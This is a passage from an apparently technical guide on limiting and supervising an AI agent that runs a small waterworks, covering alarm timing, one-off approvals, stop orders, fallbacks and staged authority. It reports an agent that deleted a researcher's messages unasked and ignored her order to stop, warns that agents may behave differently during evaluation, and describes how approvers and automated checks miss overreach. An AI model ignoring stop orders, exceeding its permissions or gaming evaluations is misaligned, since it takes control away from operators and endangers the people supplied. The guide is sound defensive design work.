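Notice is the time taken to reach somebody. Diagnosis is the time that person needs to work out what happened. Action includes travel. Plant delay is the time before the action stops the fall in level.

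The burst drains the reservoir from its normal level of 3.5 m to its limit of 2.0 m in (3.5 − 2.0) ÷ 0.75 = 2.0 hours. The site has no staff at night, and the operator on call lives 40 minutes away.

| Stage | Minutes allowed | Minutes since the burst | Level at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: the software confirms the burst | 10 | 10 | 3.38 m |
| Notice: ten minutes to reach the first operator, ten for the second | 20 | 30 | 3.13 m |
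| Diagnosis: the operator checks flows and pressures from home | 15 | 45 | 2.94 m |
| Action: 40 minutes' drive and ten to close the valve | 50 | 95 | 2.31 m |
| Plant delay: the flow settles and the level stops falling | 5 | 100 | 2.25 m |

The four stages after detection take 90 minutes, so the last safe moment to call is 30 minutes after the burst, when the reservoir is at 3.13 m. Calling at ten minutes leaves 20 minutes to spare.

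The ordinary low-level alarm at 2.5 m would sound after 80 minutes, 50 minutes too late. If the operators first learned of the burst from that alarm, the level would drop to about 1.4 m before they stopped it falling. The town would still have its reserve for firefighting but would have used nearly half the reserve for a pump failure. A fixed alarm level can't allow for how fast the water is falling, so the software should recalculate the time left every few minutes. It should use the flow meters as well as the level, since the level falls only 0.125 m in ten minutes and a small sensor fluctuation would distort the estimated rate.

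The calculation also affects which setpoints the agent may use in normal operation. Its lowest reservoir setpoint is 3.0 m, and the burst would lower the water from there to 2.0 m in 80 minutes. Detection and response take 100 minutes, so at night the minimum setpoint should be at least 3.25 m (2.0 + 0.75 × 100 ÷ 60). Alternatively, the utility could install a valve that the operator can close from home. If that cut the action time from 50 minutes to five, detection and response would take 55 minutes and a setpoint of 3.0 m would be high enough.

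Guidance on response times from other industries can be misleading. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide for process plants, gives ten minutes as the expected average time for an operator to assess an alarm, act and see the process recover. That figure is for an operator who is already in a control room, so a utility with unstaffed sites should measure its own times in night-time drills.

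### If nobody answers

Silence shouldn't count as approval of the agent's proposal. An engineer should choose the default action in advance, and the gateway should carry it out. The engineer has to weigh the harm of acting on a false alarm against the harm of doing nothing about a real one. Starting the standby pump unnecessarily wastes electricity and might overfill the reservoir, but the high-level interlock would stop the pump. Closing a remote valve unnecessarily would cut off water to 300 homes and six hydrants. Starting the pump is therefore a better default when the evidence is uncertain.

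If nobody answers by 2:30, the pump comes into service at 3:00, when the level is 2.75 m. It raises the works' output to 625 m³ an hour and slows the fall to (1,017 − 625) ÷ 800 = 0.49 m an hour, so the reservoir reaches 2.0 m at about 4:32 instead of 4:00. The higher flow also cuts CT to 48 mg·min/L, just above the required 45. Because the default only delays the fall to 2.0 m and reduces the CT margin, the system should keep calling.

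Suppose each of the two operators misses one night call in ten. If they miss calls independently, both fail to answer one time in 100. But a storm that brings down the mobile network would prevent both from answering, so at least one call should use a different route, such as a landline to another utility's staffed control room. Digital Refining notes in a white paper on alarm standards that some plants use unrealistic failure rates when they count an operator's response as a layer of protection. If a utility can't reliably get someone to the valve in time, it needs automatic isolation, perhaps a valve that closes when flow and pressure both indicate a burst.

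### Approval for one action

In the storm example, the water consumes 1.8 mg/L of chlorine and the agent asks for a dose of 2.8. The operator on call agrees, and the gateway records an approval with these terms:

| Term | Approved value |
|---|---|
| Approver | The operator on duty, under a personal login |
| Action | Change the dose once, from 2.0 to 2.8 mg/L |
| Valid until | 8 a.m. |
| Condition | Chlorine consumption stays at or above 1.2 mg/L |
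| At expiry | The agent loses the permission, and the ordinary dosing loop takes over from the current dose |

Only someone with authority over the dose should be able to approve the change. Approval from another agent doesn't count, and neither does a claim that the manager has agreed. The PLC's limits of 1.0 and 4.0 mg/L still apply, so even a mistaken approval can't set the dose to 28 mg/L.

The approval suspends the agent's range, step limit and cumulative limit for one command only. The gateway should check the plant again just before it writes the value. The minimum consumption of 1.2 mg/L keeps the residual from a 2.8 mg/L dose at or below 1.6 mg/L, the maximum for the agent's target. If the operator takes 20 minutes to answer and consumption falls to 1.0 mg/L in that time, the same dose would leave a residual of 1.8 mg/L, so the gateway should cancel the change and ask again.

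The change shouldn't automatically reverse when the approval expires. If the water still consumes 1.8 mg/L at 8 a.m., returning to the agent's maximum dose of 2.4 mg/L would leave a residual of 0.6 mg/L and a CT of 43, which is slightly too low. The gateway should call the operator before the approval expires, while there is time to renew it or choose another dose.

The approval must not widen the envelope permanently, because the dose was right only for that storm. When the water consumes 0.8 mg/L of chlorine, a dose of 2.8 mg/L leaves a residual of 2.0 mg/L, enough to set off the high-chlorine alarm. If the gateway added every approved value to the agent's range, a few approvals would give the agent the broad permission that the envelope was meant to replace.

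Users of programming agents often widen permissions this way. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users have switched off permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for system commands. About 43% of active command-line users have created rules that effectively allow almost any command. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or deadline pressure rather than growing trust. If operators keep approving the same exception, an engineer should review the envelope during working hours.

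Software can also treat an earlier approval as covering more than it does. When Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the check missed 17%. In most of the missed cases that the company examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code doesn't authorize an agent to overwrite the code's history. An approval that names one tag and one value prevents that mistake.

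### How many alarms an operator can handle

Escalations compete with alarms for the operator's attention. The main references on alarm load are ISA-18.2, an American standard; IEC 62682, its international counterpart; and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users. IChemE Safety Centre summarises their benchmarks for one operator's console:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
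| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |
| High-priority alarms | About 5% of the total | – |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. An operator might cope with ten in ten minutes for a short time if they are all simple, according to the magazine *Chemical Engineering*. These benchmarks rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the standards committees, as the magazine explains, and don't come from controlled experiments. The IChemE Safety Centre based its table on large plants with central control rooms and advises smaller plants to adjust it. It also used the third edition of EEMUA 191, and the fourth, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems*,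 came out in 2024.

If each problem takes ten minutes, six escalations an hour would fill an operator's time, even without ordinary alarms. A burst main can cause a dozen alarms within minutes, as pressures fall across the town and pumps leave their normal range. The escalation should therefore reach the operator by a separate route, such as a phone call, and group the related alarms into one message. False alarms from AI systems add to the workload, and CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that the distraction can lead to further human error.

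### Whether approval becomes a formality

People who see many harmless requests may start to approve them without thinking. This is related to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated recommendation and neglect signs that it is wrong. Research reviewed by Hossain and colleagues suggests that explanations can make the problem worse unless they make the recommendation easier to check. In one study they cite, a display that helped people find an agent's errors faster also made them overconfident.

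In the largest recent experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a programming task. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

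Anthropic published the study to support its decision to make the automated check the default. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why most people approved a dangerous command near the beginning, so reducing the number of requests is only part of the solution.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the excessive ones. Among them, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% approved a public post about the user's travels.

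Another group in Yan's study first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions. The share of excessive actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that decided each time. The comparison isn't fully randomized, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules. But an "ask" rule still postpones the decision until the agent asks. If an agent must never change an alarm threshold, the envelope should forbid it rather than leave the decision to whoever is on duty.

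Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they kept approving an AI system's actions while checking only whether the final result seemed to work. They also varied how closely they checked with the stakes and the time available, so checking less wasn't always careless. An operator might reasonably glance at a request to change the reservoir level by 5 cm but study a request to triple the chlorine dose.

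The utility can do several things to keep approval meaningful:

- **Ask rarely.** If the gateway handles routine changes within fixed limits, the operator might see two or three requests a week instead of hundreds a day.
- **Ask about plans.** Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans its agent presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were probably matters of taste, but people were at least reading the plans. An operator could approve the sequence "raise the dose, wait, then lower the tank" as a whole, and the gateway would still check each step.
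- **Require an independent reading.** Before approving a higher dose, the operator could enter the residual from a second analyser. This takes a minute and makes it harder to approve the message without looking at the plant.
- **Test the approvers.** In a drill, the system could include a request with an obvious mistake and no connection to the real pumps. Operators should know that such tests happen.

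None of these experiments involved operators of a physical plant. A trained operator responsible for a town's water might do much better than a paid tester, but nobody should assume that without evidence. Even with the best display in the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers approved about one unsafe request in four. The utility should therefore let an operator approve only actions that the plant could survive if the approval were wrong.

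Human judgement is still valuable when a person knows something the software doesn't. For example, an operator may know that what looks like a burst pipe is firefighters drawing water from the hydrants. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports evidence that experienced users let agents do more without asking first but interrupt them more often. That kind of supervision can work at a waterworks if the operator has time to intervene before a bad change affects the town. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

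### How the plant runs without the agent

Switching everything off when an agent fails can be unsafe. If the example plant stopped its chlorine pump but kept the water moving, it would send out 417 m³ of untreated water an hour once the chlorinated water in the tank ran out. If it also stopped the filling pumps, the reservoir would reach its lower limit within three hours.

Stopping the whole plant can still be right for a short time. If both chlorine pumps fail, the town can use the disinfected water already in the reservoir while someone repairs a pump, but the shutdown is safe only until that water runs out. The plant should stop the flow slowly to avoid a pressure surge.

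The three usual fallbacks have different weaknesses:

| Fallback | A storm raises chlorine consumption to 1.8 mg/L | The outlet analyser fails | A main bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | The residual falls to 0.2 mg/L | The dose remains suitable if the river doesn't change | The reservoir keeps falling |
| Return to ordinary automatic control | The loop raises the dose, but only after the tank's delay | The loop may overdose the water because of a false reading | The pumps may run harder and feed the leak |
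| Operate by hand | An operator tests the water and sets the dose | An operator uses a portable instrument | An operator closes the valve |

Manual operation works in all three cases, but getting someone to an unstaffed site takes an hour or more. The engineer therefore has to choose an automatic fallback for each tag and each kind of failure. For the chlorine dose, the fallback might be the ordinary dosing loop if the analyser passes its validity checks and the last trusted dose if it doesn't. Holding that dose gives an operator time to arrive but doesn't keep the plant safe indefinitely.

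The switch can cause a disturbance. If the old dosing loop still has last winter's target of 1.4 mg/L, it may suddenly raise the dose when it takes over. Control engineers avoid this with bumpless transfer, in which the loop starts from the present setpoint and moves gradually to its own target. The engineer should also update that target with the seasons, even while the agent is running the plant.

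The PLC should start the fallback if the gateway stops sending signals. For example, the gateway could send a signal every minute, and the PLC could take over after five missed signals. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to include AI failures, and ways to bypass or replace the AI system, in their existing safety and incident procedures. Those procedures should include the steps for disconnecting the agent, so that a night operator doesn't have to work them out during a burst.

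### Stop orders

An operator must also be able to stop an agent that seems to be working normally. An instruction in a chat window may not be enough. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without asking her and didn't stop when she told it to.

Stopping the agent's program may not be enough either. Suppose the agent in the example plant has scheduled a pump stop for 3 a.m. to save electricity and has asked a second agent to lower the water level in the contact tank. The operator stops the first agent at 2:50. If the schedule remains in the queue, the pumps will still stop at 3, during the burst. The second agent may also keep lowering the level, because nobody has told it that its task is no longer authorized.

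A stop order should therefore make the gateway do the following:

1. Refuse all new commands from the agent and revoke its credentials.
2. Delete its queued and scheduled commands.
3. Cancel the tasks it has given to other agents, and any tasks those agents have passed on.
4. Bring movements already under way, such as a closing valve, to a safe position.
5. Start the fallback and read the setpoints back to confirm it.

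To find all the delegated work, the gateway needs a record of which task started which. Each command could include the original task's number, so that cancelling that number cancels all the work that came from it. Anthropic runs its automated check when an agent delegates work and again when the results come back, because the second agent may have read something that misled it. Such checks help detect bad instructions, but the gateway still needs to be able to cancel the work.

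The order of the fourth and fifth steps depends on the settings. Suppose the agent has raised the dose to 2.4 mg/L and an operator has approved a half-full contact tank. If the fallback returned the dose to 2.0 mg/L immediately, CT would fall to 36 mg·min/L, below the 45 the plant needs, so the fallback has to refill the tank before it lowers the dose.

Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* proposes a drill for network operators. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes, including some that wait in a queue, and withdraws permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently, not just by looking at a dashboard, that the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work and the delegated tasks ended. Tsipursky also recommends credentials that expire at a set time and delegated tasks that inherit the original limits.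 He makes the same case to water utilities in Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*. Both are opinion pieces and report no test results, but a waterworks could run the drill in a day on a copy of its control software.

### Keeping up manual skill

Manual operation is a fallback only if staff can still do it. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. They recommend training people to check the AI's output against other evidence, including their own senses and separate vibration, temperature or voltage readings.

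Water utilities have already had to use these skills after cyberattacks. In November 2023, intruders attacked the controller of a booster station that pumps water to two townships outside Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The operators disconnected the controller and ran the station by hand, according to Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*. Hammer also notes that American pipeline rules require a rehearsed fallback to manual operation.

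An agent that runs the example plant well for a year could leave its operators with no practice at setting a dose or starting the standby pump. The utility could switch the agent off for one shift a month and have the operators take turns running the plant. At least one drill should be at night and begin with a phone call, because the time rule depends on how long people take to respond. If the drive and the valve took 70 minutes instead of 50, the whole response after detection would take 110 minutes. In the burst example, the software would then have to call the moment it confirmed the burst.

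## How much authority to grant, and when to widen or withdraw it

An engineer can write an envelope for almost any task, but government agencies, vendors and control engineers disagree about which tasks an agent should have. Chlorine dosing is a good test of their arguments because a wrong dose can make people ill. All figures for the example plant are illustrative.

### Should an agent set the chlorine dose?

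Nine agencies, led by CISA and ASD's ACSC, warned against using language models for safety decisions in OT in guidance published in December 2025. They reason that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone and can invent plausible but false readings. They also advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because AI may respond too slowly.

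The agencies use "safety" to mean protection from physical harm, and their examples of hazardous OT include systems that deliver chemical agents. On a strict reading, a language model should therefore never choose a chlorine dose. On a looser reading, the agent may choose the cheapest dose between 1.8 and 2.4 mg/L, because the engineer made the safety decision by approving that range.

The looser reading works only while the engineer's assumptions hold. Suppose a faulty analyser hides a rise in chlorine consumption from 1.0 to 1.2 mg/L. A dose of 2.4 mg/L still gives a CT of 86 mg·min/L, but a dose of 1.8 mg/L gives 43, below the 45 the plant needs at 10 °C. An agent that chooses the lower, cheaper dose has made a safety decision that nobody meant to give it.

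In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies went further. They would restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which rules out chlorine dosing. They also recommend deploying agents in phases and granting more autonomy as evidence accumulates. However, they wrote for IT environments and refer readers to the earlier guidance for governing AI in OT.

Vendors and some researchers favour automatic control within limits. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023) proposes introducing learned pump setpoints gradually, to allow for errors in the simulation that produced them. Ganesh Rao of RLCore, which sells a learned optimiser for waterworks, told WaterWorld that the world isn't ready for completely autonomous AI.

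A learned controller could improve chlorine dosing by predicting a rise in consumption before the outlet analyser detects it. But weather can mislead it. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023), a study of prediction at a Canadian drinking-water plant, gives the example of an agent that has correctly learned that more chemical makes the water clearer. A storm then changes the clarity for another reason, and the agent chooses a poor dose.

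RLCore's argument that people have no time to adjust a dose every five minutes is also weaker for chlorine. The example plant's agent must wait four hours between changes, so it can make at most six a day, and an operator could approve each one during working hours.

Others argue that conventional control is already good enough. *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning* (2023) tests a learned controller on laboratory water tanks but explicitly doesn't recommend it for controlling tank levels. The paper instead argues for using learned control on wastewater pH, a harder problem for which a standard feedback loop is inadequate. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly advise plants to consider established technology before AI.

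This argument is strong for chlorine at the example plant. Lowering the dose from 2.0 to 1.8 mg/L would save 2 kg of chlorine a day, or about $2,200 a year at $3 a kilogram. If pumping uses 3,000 kWh a day at $0.15 per kWh, cutting electricity use by 10% would save about $16,400 a year. The utility therefore has more reason to start an agent on the reservoir level than on the chlorine dose, although a simple timer that follows the electricity tariff might provide much of the same saving.

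### Results from cooling systems

The best-controlled field results come from air conditioning. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a learned controller on the chillers of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. They alternated it with the conventional controller, usually a day each, for three months at each site. They compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and discarded the first two hours after each handover.

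The learned controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial building. The developers took these measurements themselves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an outside review, treats the two trials as live field experiments but not as evidence of a broad, lasting rollout.

The controller had to respect 59 limits on its commands and 24 on the resulting measurements, such as temperatures. It never broke a command limit, because the software discarded forbidden commands before choosing one. It could only predict the measurements, and it sometimes broke those limits, about as often as the conventional controller did. An office can be too warm for an hour without much harm, but an hour of poor disinfection at the example plant would send out 417 m³ of poorly disinfected water.

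Google moved from advice to automatic control earlier. From 2016, an AI system recommended cooling settings for the company's data centres, and managers decided whether to use them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that this stage saved around 40% of cooling energy. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), the operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and asked for automation.

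The automatic system chose new settings every five minutes. It discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against the operators' list of constraints. A local control system then checked them again, and operators could take over at any time. Google limited the system to a narrow operating range, which reduced the energy savings, and planned to widen the range later.

By Google's own measurements, cooling efficiency was 12% above its historical level at launch and about 30% above it after nine months, but the system's safeguards are more informative for a waterworks than these savings. The survey doesn't count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because Google may have used predictive control instead.

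### Results from water and wastewater plants

No independent group appears to have published a controlled trial of AI control at a full-scale waterworks. The most ambitious use of AI control is at the Hwaseong plant in South Korea, which treats 260,000 m³ a day, 26 times as much as the example plant. Its owner, the public utility K-water, says in *AI Water Treatment Plant* that the plant operates autonomously. According to Shin (2025), K-water's AI determines settings including the chlorine injection rate.

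*Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a page from the Blue Dot Network infrastructure certification scheme, lists the project's own figures of 14% lower chemical use and 10% lower power consumption. The plant still has 25 employees who work in teams of four, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, so its record is weak evidence about a site with no staff at night.

Two other Korean projects automate coagulant dosing. In December 2025, a public research institute demonstrated seven AI models that predict the best dose every hour. The institute checks their predictions in a virtual plant before using them (Asia Business Daily, *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals*). The city of Daejeon planned to run its AI-based dosing system fully from May 2025 (Asia Business Daily, *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*).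 These systems resemble Liu's single-purpose optimiser more than a language-model agent with several tools.

American wastewater plants have reported larger savings from software that only advises operators. In Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*, two engineers from the consultancy Jacobs describe one such system, which sends recommended doses to operators' phones for them to accept or decline.

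| Plant | Chemical | Reported reduction | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pima County, Arizona | Disinfectant | 49% | Nearly 100% |
| Wilmington, Delaware | Sodium hypochlorite | 20% of cost, projected | – |
| Woonsocket, Rhode Island | Ferric chloride | 15% | About 40% at first |
| Vancouver, Washington | Polymer | 10% | Over 70% |

The article reports no controlled comparison, so other changes at the plants may explain part of these reductions. The savings also depend on how much chemical a plant used before, and Pima County had routinely dosed more disinfectant than it needed. The same 49% cut at the example plant would lower the dose to 1.02 mg/L and leave a residual of only 0.02 mg/L.

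These results show that a plant can benefit from AI without letting it write to the controls. For chlorine, where changes are few and slow, advice alone may provide most of the benefit.

### Five stages of authority

A utility that wants to go beyond advice can widen the agent's authority in stages. For the chlorine dose, they might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed for the next stage |
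|---|---|---|
| Read only | Record the dose it would choose, without showing it to operators | Good predictions through a cold spell and a storm |
| Advice | Recommend a dose, which an operator enters or ignores | An engineer can explain the large disagreements between the agent and the operators |
| Each write approved | Send a dose to the gateway, which writes it after an operator agrees | Refusals, stop orders and the fallback work in drills |
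| Narrow envelope | Set 1.9 to 2.2 mg/L while an operator is on site | Clean record in several seasons, and response times that allow night operation |
| Wider envelope | Set 1.8 to 2.4 mg/L, day and night | Fresh evidence at each expiry |

The agent should first pass tests away from the plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend starting on test infrastructure, then moving to more realistic systems, some with real control hardware, before any test in production. The earlier tests can include frozen sensors, planted instructions and other faults that operators would not deliberately cause in a live waterworks.

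A model can predict past data well but fail to predict the effect of changing a setting. Luo and colleagues found that the old controller had kept many settings the same throughout its records. Their model often ignored those settings and still predicted well, but it couldn't predict the effect of changing them. If operators at the example plant had dosed 2.0 mg/L for two years, an agent trained on their records would likewise have little data on the effect of 2.4 mg/L. The engineer should check that the agent predicts a higher residual after a higher dose, and by about the right amount.

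Operators' acceptance of the agent's advice is also weak evidence. An acceptance rate near 100% could mean the advice is excellent or that nobody checks it. During the read-only stage, the engineer can compare the agent's hidden choice of dose with the one the operator chose independently. The cases where the two doses differ are the most useful to examine, since either may be wrong.

Some effects appear too slowly for a short trial to detect. At the Canadian plant in *GVFs in the Real World*, a change in chemical dose affects the pressure on the filters within 30 minutes, but too much chemical can reduce the filters' efficiency over months. As with chlorine by-products, there may be a problem that nobody can measure yet, even after a month of good results.

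The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. The engineer should make test data look like live data, and check after each promotion whether the agent still behaves as it did in the tests.

Each stage also needs staff. MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Philip Stupak, a former US cybersecurity official, told a conference in October 2026 that small utilities typically have one to three technical employees. A utility of that size might reasonably limit an agent to giving advice, because its staff can't both review the agent's commands and keep up their manual skills.

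### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 commands without a violation. A violation here is any command that the agent shouldn't have sent, even if the gateway refused it. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of 1,000 clean commands is (1 − p)^1000. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the record can't rule out at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.003, or 0.3%

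If an agent has issued a series of commands without a violation, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is roughly three divided by the number of commands. For 1,000 commands, that is 0.3%. At 48 commands a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 0.144 violations a day, or about one a week. The real rate may be far lower, but 1,000 clean commands aren't enough to show that.

An agent that changes only the chlorine dose, at most six times a day, would need at least 167 days to send 1,000 commands. At six commands a day, a violation rate of 0.3% would mean one violation about every eight weeks.

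To show with 95% confidence that an agent averages less than one violation every ten years, a utility would have to run it for about 30 years without a violation. No trial can last that long, so the envelope has to keep a single violation from doing serious harm.

The calculation assumes that each command has the same, independent chance of being a violation. In a waterworks, commands on the same day share weather, sensors and model version. If they tend to succeed or fail together, 1,000 commands at 48 a day are closer to 21 independent observations. The record would then be consistent with violations on up to 13% of days.

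Some violations may go unnoticed, because a dose based on a false reading may look normal in the log. An engineer should therefore compare a sample of commands with laboratory results and maintenance records.

The utility also must not restart the count after each failure until it gets a clean run. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.3% per command has a 5% chance of sending 1,000 commands without a failure. If it gets ten attempts with no improvement, the chance of at least one clean run rises to 40%.

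Live trials are least informative about rare conditions. If storms that sharply raise chlorine consumption hit the example plant four times a year, a three-week trial has about a 79% chance of including none. Even if the agent handles all four storms correctly in a full year, its failure rate in storms could be as high as 53%.

A simulator can supply 1,000 storms of different sizes, some at night and some with a blocked sample line. If the agent handles them all, its failure rate is below 0.3% for storms like those in the simulator. Before relying on that figure, the engineer should check that the simulator reproduces several real storms from the plant's records.

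### When to reduce authority

An agent's record applies to the model, equipment and conditions that produced it. When one of them changes, the utility may need to move the agent back a stage.

| Trigger | What has changed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The same readings may lead to different commands | Return to advice until the new version passes the old tests |
| New pump or analyser | A command may have a different effect | Approve each write to the affected tags and recalculate their limits |
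| New season | Disinfection needs more chlorine in cold water | Load the seasonal limits and review the first commands |
| Sensor recalibration | The reading may jump although the water hasn't changed | Suspend dependent writes until an engineer checks the reading |
| Repeated refusals or operator overrides | The agent or its envelope may not suit the plant | Move back one stage and find the cause |
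| A command that could have harmed people | The earlier evidence missed a serious fault | Return to read only |

A good record is not enough, because the dose the plant needs changes with the season. At 5 °C the plant needs a residual of 0.83 mg/L, and a dose of 1.8 mg/L normally leaves only 0.8 mg/L. With the usual margin, the lowest permitted dose becomes 2.0 mg/L. An agent that issued thousands of commands in summer without a violation could break the disinfection requirement on the first cold day by keeping the same dose.

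New model versions are harder to handle when software keeps learning. Luo and colleagues retrained their controller every day, so a rule that returned each new version to an advisory role would have permanently limited it to giving advice. They wrote tests that compared the model's predictions with engineers' expectations, such as how much energy a half-degree setpoint change should save. A waterworks could run similar tests automatically on each new version, or freeze the model between scheduled reviews.

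If a language model runs on a vendor's servers, the utility may not know when the version changes. The contract should require the vendor to give notice of changes and let the utility keep the old version while it tests the new one. CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend that vendors disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice, and that contracts let the operator disable AI features.

The gateway can reduce an agent's authority automatically, but only a person should restore it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend automatically restricting an agent that behaves unexpectedly. They also say that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

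If the example plant had twelve demotion triggers a year and each one suspended the agent for two weeks, the agent would be out of use for nearly half the year. The utility can reduce this downtime by suspending only the affected tags and preparing the tests in advance. If the agent is still suspended most of the time, the plant is probably changing too often for the agent to be worth having.

### Who is accountable

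Suppose the agent lowers the disinfectant dose to 1.8 mg/L at 3 a.m. because an analyser reads too high, and the plant sends out poorly disinfected water until morning. The utility is responsible to the regulator, because American drinking-water rules apply to the water supplier whether a person, a PLC or an agent set the dose. A contract may let the utility recover money from the vendor, but it doesn't transfer responsibility for compliance.

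Within the utility, responsibility depends on what went wrong:

- The engineer who approved the envelope is responsible if its limits made no allowance for analyser error.
- The operator on call is responsible if the system rang and they ignored it, but not for a command they had no chance to see.
- Managers are responsible if they left one person to supervise more than anyone could.

The vendor may be at fault if its software didn't work as specified or if it changed the model without notice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that when several agents contribute to a decision, fragmented logs can make it hard to find which agent caused an error. They advise organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their policies, which is much easier to do before an incident.

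Existing rules don't make clear whether an AI agent can make treatment decisions normally made by certified operators. US federal rules require surface-water plants to have qualified operators on a state register, and federal guidelines expect people who make treatment decisions affecting public health to hold a certificate, which an AI agent can't do. A utility could argue that a certified operator made the decision by approving the envelope, but a state regulator might disagree. The utility should ask the regulator before it lets an agent set a dose without an operator approving each change.

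Most rules specific to AI are voluntary. The nine-agency guidance imposes no legal requirements, and the agencies note that international AI standards mostly suit IT systems and that AI may not meet the safety standards required in OT. WaterISAC, an information-sharing body for water utilities, summarises a 2024 framework from the US Department of Homeland Security that lists separate responsibilities for AI developers, cloud providers and infrastructure operators. Operators' responsibilities include deploying AI safely and monitoring its performance. WaterISAC also describes general frameworks that a utility can use to show regulators it has a responsible process, such as ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation.

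Utilities may have to report incidents. In August 2026, Mondaq advised them to review their duties under the Safe Drinking Water Act and under pending rules for reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. An agent's mistake may not count as a cyber incident if no attacker was involved, but the utility may still have to report any resulting water-quality violation.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in the supply of water. An agent that maintains disinfection is more likely to be in that class than one that only schedules pumps to save electricity, which may fall outside it. The Act's duties for high-risk systems will include human oversight and record-keeping when they take effect.

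More specific advice for water utilities is coming. Water Online's *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector*, published in September 2026, announces a guide to using AI safely and responsibly. Water Online's *SWAN Agentic AI Guidebook* describes an industry report, due in January 2027, on where agents have worked in the water sector and where utilities should avoid them.

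## A complete example envelope tested on four situations

The table below combines the example plant's limits in one envelope. All figures are illustrative, and only the reservoir's change limits are new. A step of 0.25 m is 200 m³ of water, which takes 40 minutes to add at night. A cumulative limit of 1.0 m allows one full swing a day between 3.0 and 4.0 m.

| Setpoint | Range | Step | Cumulative limit | Wait | Conditions | Escalation | Fallback |
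|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine dose | 1.8–2.4 mg/L | 0.1 mg/L | 0.3 mg/L in 24 hours | 4 hours | Two outlet analysers agree within 0.2 mg/L; consumption is 0.7–1.1 mg/L; CT is at least 45 | Call the operator if a condition fails; 20 minutes to answer | Ordinary dosing loop, or the last trusted dose if the analysers disagree |
| Booster pump pressure | 5.0–7.0 bar | 0.1 bar | 0.5 bar an hour, 2.0 bar in 24 hours | 5 minutes | Highest customers have at least 2.5 bar; no increases during an unexplained outflow | Same | Last setpoint a person approved |
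| Reservoir level | 3.0–4.0 m, or 3.25–4.0 m when nobody is on site | 0.25 m | 1.0 m in 24 hours | 1 hour | Level matches the flow meters within 0.1 m; CT is at least 45 | Same | Last approved level; standby pump if the level falls without explanation |

The agent has its own login, and the envelope lists the process engineer who approved it as the grantor. The envelope applies only at 10 °C or warmer and pH 7.5 or lower, and it expires on 30 September, before the river gets cold. If the chlorine residual stays below 0.7 mg/L for 15 minutes, the dose fallback starts regardless of what the agent reports.

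### What the agent may never write

- Alarm thresholds, and the switches that suppress alarms
- Interlocks, and the inhibits that disable them
- Control logic, including the switch between automatic and manual mode
- User accounts and passwords
- Its own envelope and the gateway's software
- Sensor calibrations and the gateway's log

The gateway already refuses any tag that isn't in the envelope. The list protects against later mistakes in editing the envelope, so the gateway should reject any new version that includes anything on the list.

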